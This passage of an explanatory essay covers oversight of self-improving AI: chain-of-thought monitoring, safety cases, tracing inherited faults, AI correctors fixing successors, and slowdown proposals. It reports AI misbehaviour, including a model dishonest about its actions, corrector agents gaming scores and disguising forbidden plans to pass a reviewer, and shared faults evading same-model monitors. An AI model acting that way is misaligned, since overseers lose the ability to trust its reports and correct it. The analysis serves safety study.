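OpenAI therefore recommends that automated graders never see this reasoning, known as the chain of thought, though separate monitors can still read it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI also wants developers to penalise models that exploit their tests, and to use AI agents to clean up training data.

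Penalties of this kind carry the same risk, because they apply only to cheating that the grader detects. Repairing the flawed task is safer, since cheating then earns no reward even if nobody notices it. But developers can repair only the flaws they know about.

Hiding the chain of thought from graders doesn't remove the pressure completely. If developers change the training until a monitor stops raising alarms, they are also selecting for models that don't set it off. This pressure is much weaker, because developers make such decisions far less often than training adjusts a model's weights.

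thezvi notes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had taken. If OpenAI retrains the base model, a better honesty score could mean that the new model is more honest, or that its dishonesty is harder to detect. One useful safeguard is to separately measure "monitorability", which is how reliably monitors can find misbehaviour in a model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company does this during training and before deployment. If recorded misbehaviour and monitorability both fell, developers would have good reason to distrust the improvement.

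### Safety cases before training continues

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a particular setting. Industries where failures can kill people have long used safety cases. A safety case requires the developer to give positive reasons for thinking a system safe, whereas a benchmark only shows that the system didn't fail a particular test.

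In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings its own complexities.

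卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes the procedure that OpenAI proposes, which is quite demanding. The training team explains how it will contain and monitor the model and train it to behave well. Another employee then writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the argument and independently estimating the risk, and the team has to respond. The reviewers include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, training pauses automatically.

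A veto could remove a faulty lineage before it produces a successor, but everyone who holds one works for the company that develops the model. OpenAI would make safety part of senior leaders' performance reviews and give auditors and an internal oversight committee access to the safety case. But the evidence would come mostly from OpenAI's own tests, some of which older models may have written or graded. A dissent report based on the same tests could repeat any errors in them.

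By 18 November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and said its new requirements were slowing its releases. The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, but OpenAI now also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and again before public release.

### Tracing and correcting inherited faults

When developers find a faulty model, they also need to find what it has influenced. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that OpenAI wants training systems to make it easy to identify every later use of a misaligned model's output, such as training data it produced or grades it gave to answers. Developers could then undo the effects. In the subliminal learning experiments, filtering the training data by content failed because the data consisted of numbers that looked harmless. Records of origin would let a developer delete such data without recognising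 anything wrong with it. But the developer might have to retrain every model that had learned from the data, and the records wouldn't cover text that had already reached the web.

AIs could also correct each new model before it helps to build another. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested this on ten known faults, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking and reward hacking. For each fault, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to correct a small open model. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper. After a monitor approved the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agents could build on one another's work.

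The score combined three to five tests of the same fault. For each test, the program calculated what fraction of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the method had closed. It then took the geometric mean of these fractions, so a method that closed half the gap on two tests and none on a third scored zero. The researchers also rejected methods that significantly worsened the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

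The agents found methods that reduced all ten faults. The improvements carried over to a test the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger. They also held for almost every fault in longer audits, which put the model in simulated situations designed to provoke misbehaviour.

For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each and contributed 30 ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored methods, so luck probably raised it. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison of ability.

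Five agents working for 48 hours at $4 an hour each cost $960, not counting the chips used for training, while eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200. The agents did no better when they started from a human idea, which suggests that they didn't need people to choose a direction, although people had chosen the faults and the tests.

Another experiment was closer to the case of an older model correcting its successor. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours it tested more than 50 solutions. The best used only about 2,400 training examples and reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. This is encouraging evidence that a corrector needn't be more capable than the model it corrects. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and the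 score covered only the ten faults.

### If the corrector has the same fault

A corrector could miss a fault that it shares. In the main experiments, the agents and the monitor that approved their code were all Claude Opus 4.8. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of faulty methods. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% of faulty methods get past both. If they are copies of one model and make the same mistakes, 10% still get through.

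Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping that random variation would raise its score. Other agents disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer or made training data that imitated the tests. None of the methods that relied on cheating became a reported method. However, the 2.4% includes only the cheating the researchers detected, and they say their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

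A fault that nobody has a test for could survive for many generations, even if every corrector were honest and the models improved on all ten known faults. Chen and colleagues suggest training a system to predict new faults from those of earlier models. They also worry about faults that appear only after days of work. Measuring these takes so long that alignment might improve more slowly than capability.

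Using a corrector from a different lineage would make shared faults less likely, though models from different companies learn from much of the same text. In the main experiments, the researchers also stopped the agents from training a model on the agents' own output, which prevented one way of passing on traits. About 74% of the methods used the target model's own output instead. That avoids passing on the corrector's traits, but in Roe and colleagues' experiments, repeatedly training a model to prefer its own answers could strengthen traits it already had.

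### Slowing the cycle

Calls to slow AI development grew in 2026, with a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" in July and an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in September. Amodei wanted AI companies to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Anthropic pledged to accept embedded evaluators, who are outside experts with access similar to an employee's. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised to do the same. By early December, such evaluators were working with Anthropic, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

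On 30 November, Amodei published a second essay, proposing principles for legislation. The proposal most relevant to selection is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model may help build a more capable one. Amodei compared the wait to a control rod, which limits the speed of a nuclear reaction (quoted in Gupta, *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*).

The 50 generations in the earlier example would take at least twelve years with a 90-day wait, but could take as little as two with the 14-day wait that Anthropic is introducing. The extra time helps only if people can detect the trait during it.

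The wait also has gaps. It applies only to newly trained models, so it wouldn't slow changes to a scaffold like those the Darwin Gödel Machine makes. Anthropic's version exempts safety work, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If safety work includes correcting a successor, a new model could shape its successor before anyone had finished studying the new model itself.

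Anthropic has postponed pre-training its next frontier model from November to January to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by then. OpenAI paused some training in August and later suspended work on its most capable models again. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports OpenAI's position that companies shouldn't pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until they can do so safely.

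All these measures are voluntary. Amodei argues that even one company abandoning its commitments can put the public at risk, and OpenAI complains that it has to make costly safety decisions without knowing whether competitors apply similar standards. Hours after Amodei's second essay, OpenAI proposed common standards that would limit how far AI may exceed human abilities. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before crossing each limit, but OpenAI did not specify who would enforce this.

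OpenAI would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports. A company could therefore build much more capable agents while staying under the limit, and competition would favour the improvements perplexity misses.

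Some critics think slowing down isn't enough. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes a bill by Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders that would permanently ban superintelligent AI. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, considers a full halt neither feasible nor desirable. He believes safe AI is possible, and he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

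### The case against restrictions

The US government has resisted strict limits on the pace of development. President Donald Trump has argued for lighter rules, warning that China could catch up and that tough regulation could slow American progress. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If the lead is that large, a six-week delay would use up about an eighth to a quarter of it, unless Chinese companies also slowed down. Amodei would protect the lead by blocking exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China, which he says would give American companies room to be more careful.

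Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects to giving officials so much power. He says Amodei's plan makes the regulator a single point of failure and doesn't explain how to keep it trustworthy. He also expects the largest companies to write the rules in their own favour. His objections apply even more strongly to central control over all AI copying. They are reasons to limit and supervise the regulator, but not evidence that companies will restrain themselves without one.

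In *Instrumental succession*, Estep (2026) makes a broader case for letting AI improve itself. He argues that today's language models have no fixed goal of their own and serve the changing goals of their users. In his view, the companies that run them do what people fear a power-seeking AI would do, such as protecting the system, obtaining resources for it and making it more capable. Control then passes to AI gradually, he argues, because people keep delegating more decisions to it.

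Estep would allow AI to improve itself with people in the loop, and would study when people can safely give up particular oversight roles. He opposes unnecessary technical barriers to more capable AI or to communication that would let separate AIs merge. He hopes merging the major systems would end the destructive competition between them.

Merging all AIs into one system would leave no rival lineages to select between. But the merged system could still select among its own parts, and people would have no alternative if it proved faulty. Until the merger was complete, open communication would let traits pass between lineages, and merging is one of the sources of variation that Rana and Singh want regulators to look for. OpenAI, by contrast, tests whether its models can contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from.

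Estep accepts that some selection may act on AI, but he doubts that the usual conditions for natural selection, such as large populations and regular new variation, are present to any great extent. This is a reasonable objection to strong claims about today's models, but it is less convincing as a guide to policy, because automated development could create both conditions. Estep also acknowledges that meaningful oversight becomes hard to sustain once AI's output is too complex for people to review carefully, yet his plan depends on people being able to supervise the whole system after giving up many of the individual checks.
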